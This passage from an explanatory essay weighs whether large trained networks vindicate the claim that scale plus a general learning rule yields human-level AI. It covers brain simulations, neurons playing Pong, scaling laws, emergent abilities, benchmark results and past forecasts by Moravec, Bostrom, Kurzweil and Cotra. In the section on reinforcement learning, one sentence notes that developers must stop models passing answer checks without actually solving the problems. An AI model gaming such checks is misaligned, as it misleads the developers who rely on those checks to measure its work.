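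The shuffling test would be useful for any claim of this kind. If a virtual fly walks just as well after someone shuffles its copied wiring, that wiring isn't responsible for the walking.

### Markram's ten years

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate brain tissue in great biological detail. At the TEDGlobal conference in 2009, he said building a human brain was not impossible and that his team could do it within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose to fund his larger Human Brain Project, and it expected the funding to reach about a billion euros over a decade.

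Many neuroscientists thought the plan was premature. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow focus and management. The project changed its leadership the following year and then put more effort into shared tools. When it ended in 2023, it had produced detailed brain atlases, a research platform called EBRAINS and computers with brain-inspired chips, but not a simulated human brain.

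The Blue Brain Project's main result before the promised date was a 2015 simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a piece of young rat cortex smaller than a grain of rice. A later model, about 140 times larger, covered much of the rat cortex that handles touch. It had about one neuron for every 20,000 in a human brain. The project closed at the end of 2024.

The larger model produced some useful results. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* reports that the model recreated five laboratory experiments, although the team had used two of them to adjust it. The paper also shows that the researchers had to fill many gaps in their data. They used data from mice for rats, from adult animals for young ones, and from two parts of the touch area for the rest of it. One reviewer of the worm-brained fly called Blue Brain a "failed" mega-project and a warning that adding detail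 may not bring understanding. That verdict is a little harsh on the science, but it is fair if the project is judged by its 2009 promise.

### A mouse cortex at one thirty-second of normal speed

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team reported a simulation of an entire mouse cortex. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the simulation has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. The team divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments and calculated the electrical activity in each compartment. They used all of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs over 400 quadrillion operations a second.

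Simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds, which is fast for a model this detailed. Scaling the simulation up to the human cortex's 21 billion neurons and running it in real time would take about 3 × 10²² operations a second, assuming Fugaku ran at its peak speed. This is fairly close to the Future of Humanity Institute's estimate for this level of detail.

Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the team's leaders, told GeekWire that a model like this is not necessarily complete or accurate. The simulated connections can't change with experience, so the simulated cortex can't learn. It also lacks detailed sensory input and the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave. The video in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex at rest, and the team did not claim that the model could do anything a mouse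 does.

The simulation is also not a copy of any particular mouse's brain. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain, so the team had to infer most of the connections from more general data about cell types and links between regions. Arkhipov thinks Fugaku could hold a similar simulation of a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, but says making it realistic would take much more experimental data. More computing power would therefore let researchers build bigger simulations, but not necessarily ones that behave more like animals.

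Mapping a brain's wiring is getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images of one mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

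Recording what neurons do may be harder than mapping their wiring, because researchers can take as long as they like to scan a dead brain but must record a living one while it works. By late 2025, nobody had recorded over 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time, even in the worm. The best available plan is to learn how structure relates to activity in small animals, then use that relationship to fill in the missing values for larger ones. Results from the fly's visual system suggest that this can work for one well-understood circuit, but those from the worm suggest that researchers will also need to measure chemicals that don't appear on the wiring map.

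### Living neurons without a brain

Neurons in a dish provide the opposite test. They lack the organisation of a brain, but they are real, so the test doesn't depend on whether artificial units can do what neurons do. *In Vitro Neurons Learn and Exhibit Sentience When Embodied in a Simulated Game-World* (2022) describes how Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs taught such neurons to play a simplified version of the video game Pong.

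About 800,000 human or mouse neurons grew on a chip covered with tiny electrodes, which connected them to a game of Pong. The position of the active electrodes signalled the ball's height, and the rate of their pulses signalled how far away it was. A computer read the activity in other areas of the dish and moved the paddle up or down depending on which area was more active.

A dish of neurons has no built-in goal of winning, so the researchers needed to give it feedback. The neurons received a brief, regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random stimulation when it missed. The idea came from a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the paper, that neurons adjust their activity to make their inputs more predictable.

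Within about five minutes, the cultures began to keep the ball in play longer. Cultures that received no feedback did not improve in the same way, which suggests the feedback caused the improvement. But the improvement was small, and the neurons still missed often.

Other neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "sentience". In *A Response to Claims of Emergent Intelligence and Sentience in a Dish* (2023), Fuat Balcı and colleagues argued that the results did not justify calling the cultures sentient or intelligent. Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience as responding to sensory information in an adaptive way, a much lower standard than most readers would assume. Their results are better evidence that neurons can adapt to feedback than that the neurons understood the game.

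The dish held about six times as many neurons as a fly's brain, but a fly can walk, feed, groom itself and find its way around. This is good evidence that having enough neurons doesn't produce much competence if they aren't properly organised. A supporter of the sufficiency claim could fairly reply that the neurons had only minutes of practice, through a handful of electrodes, and no well-designed training procedure. In 2013 researchers at the company DeepMind trained a small artificial network to play Pong better than an expert human player, using far more practice than the neurons had and a learning rule chosen for the task.

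## What large trained networks have shown

DeepMind's Pong network was tiny by today's standards. In 2012 the network AlexNet labelled the photographs in ImageNet far more accurately than its rivals, and since then developers have trained ever larger networks on ever more data. These networks are the best test of premise 4 so far, because nobody could previously try a general learning rule on anything like this scale.

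Most of the evidence comes from language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, components called attention heads calculate how much to draw on each earlier token. During pretraining, the main stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token, and backpropagation adjusts its weights, or parameters, to reduce the error.

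### How the error falls

The usual measure of this error is the loss. If a model gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A model that is certain and right has a loss of 0, and one that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. A scaling law relates the average loss to the resources that went into the model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

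L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which word follows "my favourite colour is". The middle term shrinks as the network grows, and the last shrinks as the training data grows.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original values fitted it badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The formula can be illustrated by applying these values to Gopher, an existing model, and Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their law.

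| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted total, with E | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Gopher and Chinchilla needed similar amounts of compute, about 5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ FLOP respectively. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on nearly five times as much text, and it did better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, over 7 points more than Gopher. Developers had been making their networks too big for the amount of text they trained them on, which is evidence against the view that size is what counts.

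The formula also shows that further progress takes much more compute. If developers increased Chinchilla's parameters and data in equal proportion until training took ten times the compute, the predicted loss would fall only from 1.974 to 1.921, which removes about a third of the loss above E. Halving the loss above E would take about 50 times the compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. Developers often train smaller models on far more text than that ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

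This regularity supports premise 4, because the same simple procedure keeps working as the network grows, and developers can estimate in advance how well a bigger model will predict text. But the formula doesn't predict what the model will be able to do. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 0.1 to nearly 1. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00023, too little to notice on a graph.

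### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, a definition they traced to Anderson's essay. They listed dozens of examples. GPT-3 models were almost always wrong at three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. LaMDA, another family of models, improved sharply at about 10²³ FLOP. The threshold therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and they said that better data might lower it.

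One of their examples supports the sufficiency claim particularly well. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, a later model with the same general design and about eight times the training compute, did clearly better than chance. In this case more scale was enough, and the developers' suspicion was wrong.

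In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, roughly independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of L digits right with probability of about p^L. With five digits, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%, so the score can stay near zero and then rise sharply while the model improves steadily.

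"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which give all or nothing for each answer. GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size when they got partial credit for nearly correct sums, and even the small models did better than chance when tested on many more questions. Scoring image networks more harshly made abilities seem to appear suddenly in them too.

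This explains many of the graphs, but it doesn't make abilities easy to forecast. Someone who wants the total of a bill needs every digit to be right, so the harsh score is often the one that matters. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six of their tasks improved before the scores did, but they still could not use it to predict when the scores would rise.

Later studies support each side in part. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that exam performance improved only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with the gradual scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues recommended. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then rose suddenly. But a trend fitted to the weaker models predicted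 how the stronger ones did on every step except the last, which in one set of problems was a simple division. The paper's explanation is that errors in the earlier steps had been adding up.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) pointed out that researchers usually train only one network of each size. They trained hundreds of small transformers, identical except for their random starting weights and the order of the data, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that works for longer numbers and those that had not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size, but a researcher who trained one network of each size would probably have seen a sudden jump. The two groups remained distinct under gradual scoring, so the scoring alone does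 not explain the jumps. The jumps also do not mark a fixed size at which the ability becomes possible.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a network when it gains an ability. They tested whether models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten of each size, could continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but at different points in training. The ability appeared abruptly each time, when several attention heads started attending to the right earlier tokens. When the researchers applied the later attention patterns to a copy of the network saved just before this point, it immediately gained most of the ability.

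They also trained networks on artificial puzzles for which they knew the right attention pattern. On one long puzzle, the network made no progress until they nudged its attention towards that pattern, and then it learned immediately. The network could already represent a solution, but training did not find it without the nudge. These experiments suggest that a larger network finds such solutions more often, which is roughly what premise 4 requires. They also show that a small amount of design can sometimes replace a large increase in size. However, the experiments all used small networks, and nobody trains ten copies of the largest models to see how much their results depend on luck.

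### What the newest systems can do

Recent models have quickly mastered tests designed to be very hard for them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch corrected many faulty problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43 between them.

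ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's puzzles, puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it must work out. People can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, keeps track of what has happened and carries out the model's moves. The foundation uses its standard harness to compare different companies' models. The other harness had features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, which is the material available to the model at any moment.

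The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is remarkable on either harness. But the network was the same on both, so the remaining 37 points came from software that people wrote. Someone who thinks a network needs "little further design" has to decide whether such software counts as further design. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had reached general intelligence.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's table of January 2026, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

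A correction in March 2026 lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length. Most of the test tasks involve software, and a real job has many tasks that are harder to specify and score, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace a worker for two days.

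Ganguli argues against the generality of these systems, partly because they make mistakes that no person would make. Changes too small for anyone to see can cause a network to label a picture as something completely different. Networks also confidently identify some images as cats or dogs when people see only noise. He thinks this shows that AI perceives and thinks in a fundamentally different and less robust way than people do. He also thinks only humans go far beyond what they have learned, as physicists did in getting from Newton to Einstein in about ten generations.

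The strange mistakes are good evidence that networks don't see as people do, but a system can be very competent without seeing that way. The mistakes matter for competence when they turn up in ordinary use or someone causes them deliberately. His comparison with physics sets a very high bar, since most people discover no new physics either, and he made it before the September results on ARC-AGI-3. But it does identify something that a benchmark with known answers can't easily test.

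### More computing or better methods

The last decade's progress would support the sufficiency claim far more strongly if nearly all of it came from hardware than if it came from new ideas. Researchers compare the two by estimating how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result. Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the compute that developers used grew about ten million times. In powers of ten, this is a little over four for methods and seven for compute, so compute accounts for about three fifths of the combined gain.

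Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods had made training more efficient. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its newer methods with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer methods made training less than twice as efficient. All the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, together made training only 7.9 times as efficient at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

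Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, a leading type of language network before 2017, which reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extending this trend to the compute that developers used in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. Balancing size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplies the gain by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

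The figure of 352 is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM experiments used under 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the trend has to hold across about five powers of ten. If the figure is roughly right, one change of architecture mattered more than all the small improvements together, which supports people who stress discovery. The other side can point out that the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year, and at that rate a factor of 352 is about four years of growth. On this estimate, researchers who had kept the LSTM would still have made progress, but they would have been several years behind, and the gap would have grown as they scaled up.

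The data also improved. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined each year's publicly known training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better methods. The 2019 collection contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, the people building these collections started with a much larger part of the web and trained other models to predict which pages would be useful.

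This result doesn't contradict that of Gundlach and colleagues. The 2019 method was already a transformer, so the experiment leaves out the most important change. Patel and Han also think better methods mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show. With the old methods, large runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. They also suspect careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room for a lot of poor text.

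Nobody knows the overall shares precisely. Epoch AI collected estimates of how much more efficient pretraining becomes each year, and they range from a factor of about 1.1 to a factor of 300. The estimates are uncertain partly because the result depends on which models researchers compare the new ones with. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of recent transformers would appear to become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but no more efficient relative to ordinary transformers.

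### Human text, practice and tools

Whatever share of the progress came from compute, compute was useful only because developers had data to train models on. The largest part of that data was text, and people had written almost all of it for other purposes, at no cost to the developers. A model that learns to predict this text learns a great deal that people had already worked out.

More recent gains have come from reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that has to pass a test. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in its successful attempts. A model can learn this way without anyone writing out the solutions, and it can become better at solving problems than the people whose text it was trained on.

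Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem once in a billion attempts rather than once in a hundred, training has practically no successes to reinforce. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning began to work for language models largely because pretraining had made them good enough to earn some reward from the start. If he is right, pretraining on human text saved time and also brought the models to the point where practice could help them.

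The practice also requires people to choose the problems, write the programs that check the answers, and stop models from passing the check without solving the problem. Good expected that teaching a learning machine would take about as much skill as teaching a child. Developers today need a large engineering staff, although they can increasingly use models to write the problems.

Tools make up for some of what the network does badly. A model that can run code doesn't have to multiply large numbers itself, and one that can keep notes in a file can work on a task for longer than its context would allow. The network still has to decide when to use a tool and what to do with the result, so its use of tools is as legitimate as a mathematician's use of paper. But tools make it harder to attribute the competence to the network alone, as the two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

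### What a child hears and what a model reads

Ganguli estimates that a model is trained on ten trillion words, while a person takes in a hundred million. He calculates that a person would need about 240,000 years to read the model's training text.

The scaling law can be used to estimate roughly how well a network of Chinchilla's size would do if it read only a hundred million words, or about 130 million tokens. It predicts a loss of about 4.1, which means the network would typically give the correct next token a probability of 1.6%, compared with Chinchilla's 14%. The smallest data set in the experiments had five billion tokens, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But such a network would clearly write very badly, while a person who has encountered that many words can usually hold a conversation and learn a trade.

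Ganguli accepts that children also learn by seeing and acting, but he doubts that watching more scenes and objects could explain how people arrived at quantum mechanics. He thinks the way people learn is more important. Adults choose what to teach children and in what order, rather than reading them random sentences from the internet and asking for the next word. Children also try things out to see what happens, and they can revise a belief after a single surprise. On this view, builders will also need to work out how to teach a machine.

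In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), Patel writes that models may not have become much better at learning from little data over the last few years. He thinks developers may mostly have given them much more varied and better data. That would explain how models can do well on many tests and still learn slowly.

### Whether this vindicates the claim

Some researchers think the question is already settled. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. They pointed out that people in a Turing test had judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the real humans to be. Models had also earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped to prove theorems and suggested scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial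 General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines exist.

If the comment is right, a general learning rule and a great deal of computing produced human-level AI, and premise 4 looks very plausible. A common objection is that the comment compares people and models as if both were black boxes. We know how developers build and train a model, so we may have reasons to interpret an answer from a model differently from the same answer given by a person. This objection is fair if the question is what goes on inside, but it is weaker if intelligence means competence, because we judge competence by the answers.

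A better objection is that the evidence is too narrow. Passing for human in a short conversation requires much less than doing nearly everything a human mind can do. The mathematical results are far more impressive, but reinforcement learning works best on problems like these, which are clearly stated and usually easier to check than to solve. So Chen and colleagues may be right by their own standard without having shown that machines have reached the level the sufficiency claim predicts.

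People who emphasise the slow learning and odd mistakes of today's networks argue that the claim hasn't yet passed its test, because these networks are not general enough to count as a success. Their position would be stronger if they named in advance the tasks that large networks will go on failing. ARC-AGI-3 was an attempt to do that for the ability to learn unfamiliar rules, and networks kept failing it for about six months, or a little longer if only results from the standard harness count.

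One can also accept that networks have become highly capable but deny that they did so with little further design. People supplied and filtered the text, invented the transformer, wrote the problems for reinforcement learning and built the tools. This position fits the history better than the view that the network alone produced these abilities. But the human contributions don't all count equally against the claim. Human text counts little, since the most careful version of the claim always included rich experience. The transformer is a short design that works for text, pictures and sound, the sort of simple starting structure that Bostrom hoped for. The hand-made problems and harnesses count more, because developers often build them for particular kinds of task.

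Training a large network on only what a child gets could help to separate these views. It would get about a hundred million words, some years of sights and sounds, and a real or simulated body to try things out with. If it became generally competent, the trillions of words and the specially designed problems were a shortcut. If it didn't, they provided something that a learning rule and a large network can't get from a child's experience, and the builder would still have to find out what a child's brain has that the network lacks.

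## How forecasts built on the premise turned out

Premise 5 is that the date of human-level AI is predictable because hardware growth is. People have based forecasts on this premise, or on premises 1 to 4, since the 1950s. Many of these forecasts give one date for adequate hardware and another for the intelligence itself. The two need separate scores because the hardware dates have mostly held up much better.

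### The perceptron and the ultraintelligent machine

In July 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy, which paid for Rosenblatt's work, expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The article gave a date only for the first machine, which the Navy hoped to have in about a year for $100,000. In 1960 Rosenblatt's laboratory demonstrated the Mark I, which recognised simple shapes. The rest of the forecast had no deadline, so nobody can say when it failed. Networks now talk and write, but they have hidden layers, which Rosenblatt's learning rule couldn't train.

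In his 1965 monograph, Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He had guessed what the artificial neurons might cost, but he had no price trend from which to estimate when anyone could afford them. One missed forecast doesn't prove that odds slightly better than even were unreasonable. But more than 25 years after the century ended, no one has built such a machine, so he was probably too confident.

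### Moravec's ten years

In his 1976 essay, Moravec based his forecast on a price trend. He calculated that about a million small computers would match a human nervous system. They would cost around $1,000 each in bulk, so a million dollars would buy a thousand. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, because manufacturers were about to put cheap processors into cars and washing machines, and then tenfold in the five years after that. By 1986 a million dollars would therefore buy the equivalent of a million machines, "putting human equivalence within reach". In his 1978 revision, he expected a suitable system to provide the means for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

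Moravec's later writings show how far off this was. According to Moravec, a low-end personal computer that ran at 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in 1990, roughly the price he had assumed for 1976. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that performed over ten trillion operations a second and cost about six million dollars. That is about $600,000 for each trillion operations a second, the speed he had once thought a brain needed. By 2004, then, a million dollars could buy the machine he had forecast, up to 18 years late.

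Most of the delay seems to come from the starting price. Between 1990 and 2004 the cost of 1 MIPS fell from $1,000 to about 60 cents, a factor of nearly 1,700 in 14 years. He had predicted a factor of 1,000 in ten years.

By the end of the 1970s he had given up on a crash programme for AI. He thought an effort on the scale of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce the necessary supercomputer in about 20 years. That forecast was accurate. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, as Bostrom noted, and the US government had ordered one twice as fast for work on its nuclear stockpile. The government received that computer, but nobody used it to try to build a mind.

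### Whether Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010

In Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a fictional Moravec in 1988 predicts strong AI around 2010. Paul Christiano objected in the comments that this was uncharitable and probably a misreading. He quoted what seemed to be the source, a passage from Moravec's book *Mind Children*. In it, Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need ten trillion operations a second. If prices kept falling at the same rate, a computer that fast would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030.

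These dates are for hardware at two prices. In his 2004 account, Moravec also describes his 1988 forecast as a plot of falling computer costs, although he remembers that the cheaper machine would cost $10,000 and arrive in about 2020 or 2030. He introduces the account as a history of when he expected robots with human-level intelligence, yet every date in it is for computing power. This habit probably explains some of the confusion.

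Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) also gives later dates for intelligence. Moravec expected human equivalence in machines within forty years, or by 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and concluded that this date, too, was for computing power on a personal computer. Kirkus Reviews quotes the book's clearer opening claim that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038.

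Christiano was right about 2010, the year by which Moravec forecast that a rich laboratory could buy the hardware. Moravec expected intelligent robots to be common about three decades later. In the comment Christiano was answering, Yudkowsky had suggested that Moravec might have updated his argument in 1998, after ten more years had made the earlier prediction look less likely. Moravec did raise his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold over those ten years. But computer prices had also begun to fall faster, which roughly cancelled out the increase, so he kept 2030 as the date for a $1,000 machine.

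Both hardware forecasts from 1988 came true early. The Virginia Tech cluster met the first about six years early and for less money than predicted. By 2017 a $699 graphics card could perform about 11 trillion floating-point operations per second, so the second forecast came true roughly a decade early, even after adding the price of the rest of the computer. *Mind Children* also predicted a general-purpose robot for the home within ten years, and that forecast failed.

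### The same date for twenty years

In 1998 Moravec expected cheap computers with the power of a brain in the 2020s and thought the pace of progress would make humanlike robots "possible before the middle of the next century". The robots could therefore come up to about 20 years after the hardware. Gwern Branwen argued in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Moravec treated hardware only as a prerequisite, since research can't really start until researchers have the machines. Branwen compared this with deep learning, which did not take off as soon as computing became cheap enough.

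Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 passed 100 trillion low-precision operations a second by about 2020, so Moravec's hardware date was right or slightly too late. A low-precision operation does less than an ordinary instruction, but even if it took a few of them to match one instruction, the date would move by only a year or two.

He hardly changed his date for intelligence after this. Moravec (2003) expected robots to reach "human-scale intelligence before 2050". In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008; online 2009), he wrote that by 2040 there would be a freely moving machine with "the intellectual capabilities of a human being". He estimated that a typical personal computer would need 20 or 30 years to become the required 10,000 or more times as powerful. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, so his estimate implies one doubling every 18 to 27 months.

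The article also makes a much nearer-term forecast, that by 2010 robots as big as people and roughly as clever as lizards would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. The 1999 version of *Rise of the Robots* already gave this date. When he republished it in 2008, with two years left, no such robot was on sale. Hardware was not the problem, since he thought a lizard's mind would take 20,000 MIPS and mentioned desktop computers that already reached 50,000.

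In the 2008 article he also described what would count against his assumption that greater computing power leads to human-level abilities. People would someday find particular skills that "elude implementation in robots" even when the robots have enough computing power to match a whole brain. By his estimate, affordable computers have had that power for several years, but no robot yet has the dexterity of a young child. This is some evidence against his assumption, but he did not say how long a skill would have to be missing before it counted. Robots have also improved at household tasks since computers reached that power, so they may simply be acquiring these skills later than he expected.

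### Bostrom's three dates and Kurzweil's bet

In a 1998 paper, Bostrom predicted that supercomputers would reach the lower estimate of the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008 and the upper estimate between 2015 and 2024. They reached both on time. He thought leading AI laboratories would have the same capacity within another ten years. They had it by about 2020, when the largest of them trained networks on thousands of chips that each performed around 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second.

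He gave 2012 as his second date, guessing that neuroscientists might by then know enough about the brain's basic principles for builders to copy them. They did not, but by coincidence AlexNet won its competition that year. Its developers trained it with backpropagation, which he had expected to scale badly, and did not need the brain's own learning rules.

The third date was 2033. Bostrom had outlined a case for superintelligence arriving by then, and he later added several postscripts to the paper. In 2000 he thought hardware was moving somewhat faster than expected, and cited IBM's plan for a machine performing over 10¹⁵ operations a second by about 2005. He added, "Software progress is more difficult to quantify". By October 2005 the computing speed record had passed Moravec's estimate for the brain without any breakthrough in general AI, but it was only about a quarter of IBM's target.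 In 2008 Bostrom gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50% probability. That forecast can't be scored until 2033, and even then a probability below 50% will be compatible with either result.

Kurzweil made firmer forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain by 2019, and that by 2029 machines would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2019 a graphics card costing about $1,000 performed roughly 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second, or 1/200 of his figure. His hardware forecast was too early, by nearly eight years if performance at that price doubles every year.

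Kurzweil did not change his date for intelligence. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules require each judge to interview each candidate for two hours. Language models have already passed much shorter tests, so Kurzweil may well win, though that would not establish human-level AI.

### How Cotra's model works

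Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed forecast of this kind in 2020. She forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most readers treated this as much the same as human-level AI, although the two differ slightly. Unlike Moravec, she concentrated on the computing needed to train a network, which depends only partly on the computing needed to run it.

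Her model has four steps.

1. Choose several biological anchors, each of which gives an estimate of the training compute that transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020.
2. Give each anchor a weight and combine them into one range of estimates.
3. Project how much effective compute the largest training run will have each year. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the methods of the time use them.
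4. Find the probability, for each year, that the available compute exceeds the requirement. The median forecast is the year in which this reaches 50%.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, counts five anchors, but Cotra's report has six. The smallest is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain does 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The largest is all the computing done by animals' nervous systems over the whole of evolution. Tiny worms account for most of this total because there are so many of them. If 10²¹ worms each do 10⁴ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. Alexander gives 10⁴⁵, which seems to be a mistake. Another anchor assumes a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

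The remaining three received most of the weight. They assume a network about as large as a brain and differ in how long it must run before it gets feedback on its performance. A network that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and needs 10¹⁴ training examples would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train if each example lasted one second. If feedback came only after an hour, each example would take 3,600 times as much computing, and the total would rise to 3.6 × 10³³ FLOP. The total would be higher still for projects that last months or years.

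Combining all the anchors gave a median requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly 10¹² times the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. According to Alexander, Cotra's median date was 2053, and she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour.

GPT-4 was trained with roughly ten to twenty times the compute of the smallest anchor, the childhood figure, and it was not human-level AI. This is only weak evidence against Cotra's forecast, because she gave that anchor just 5% of the weight. The choice of anchor had little effect on the median date. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, and keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date.

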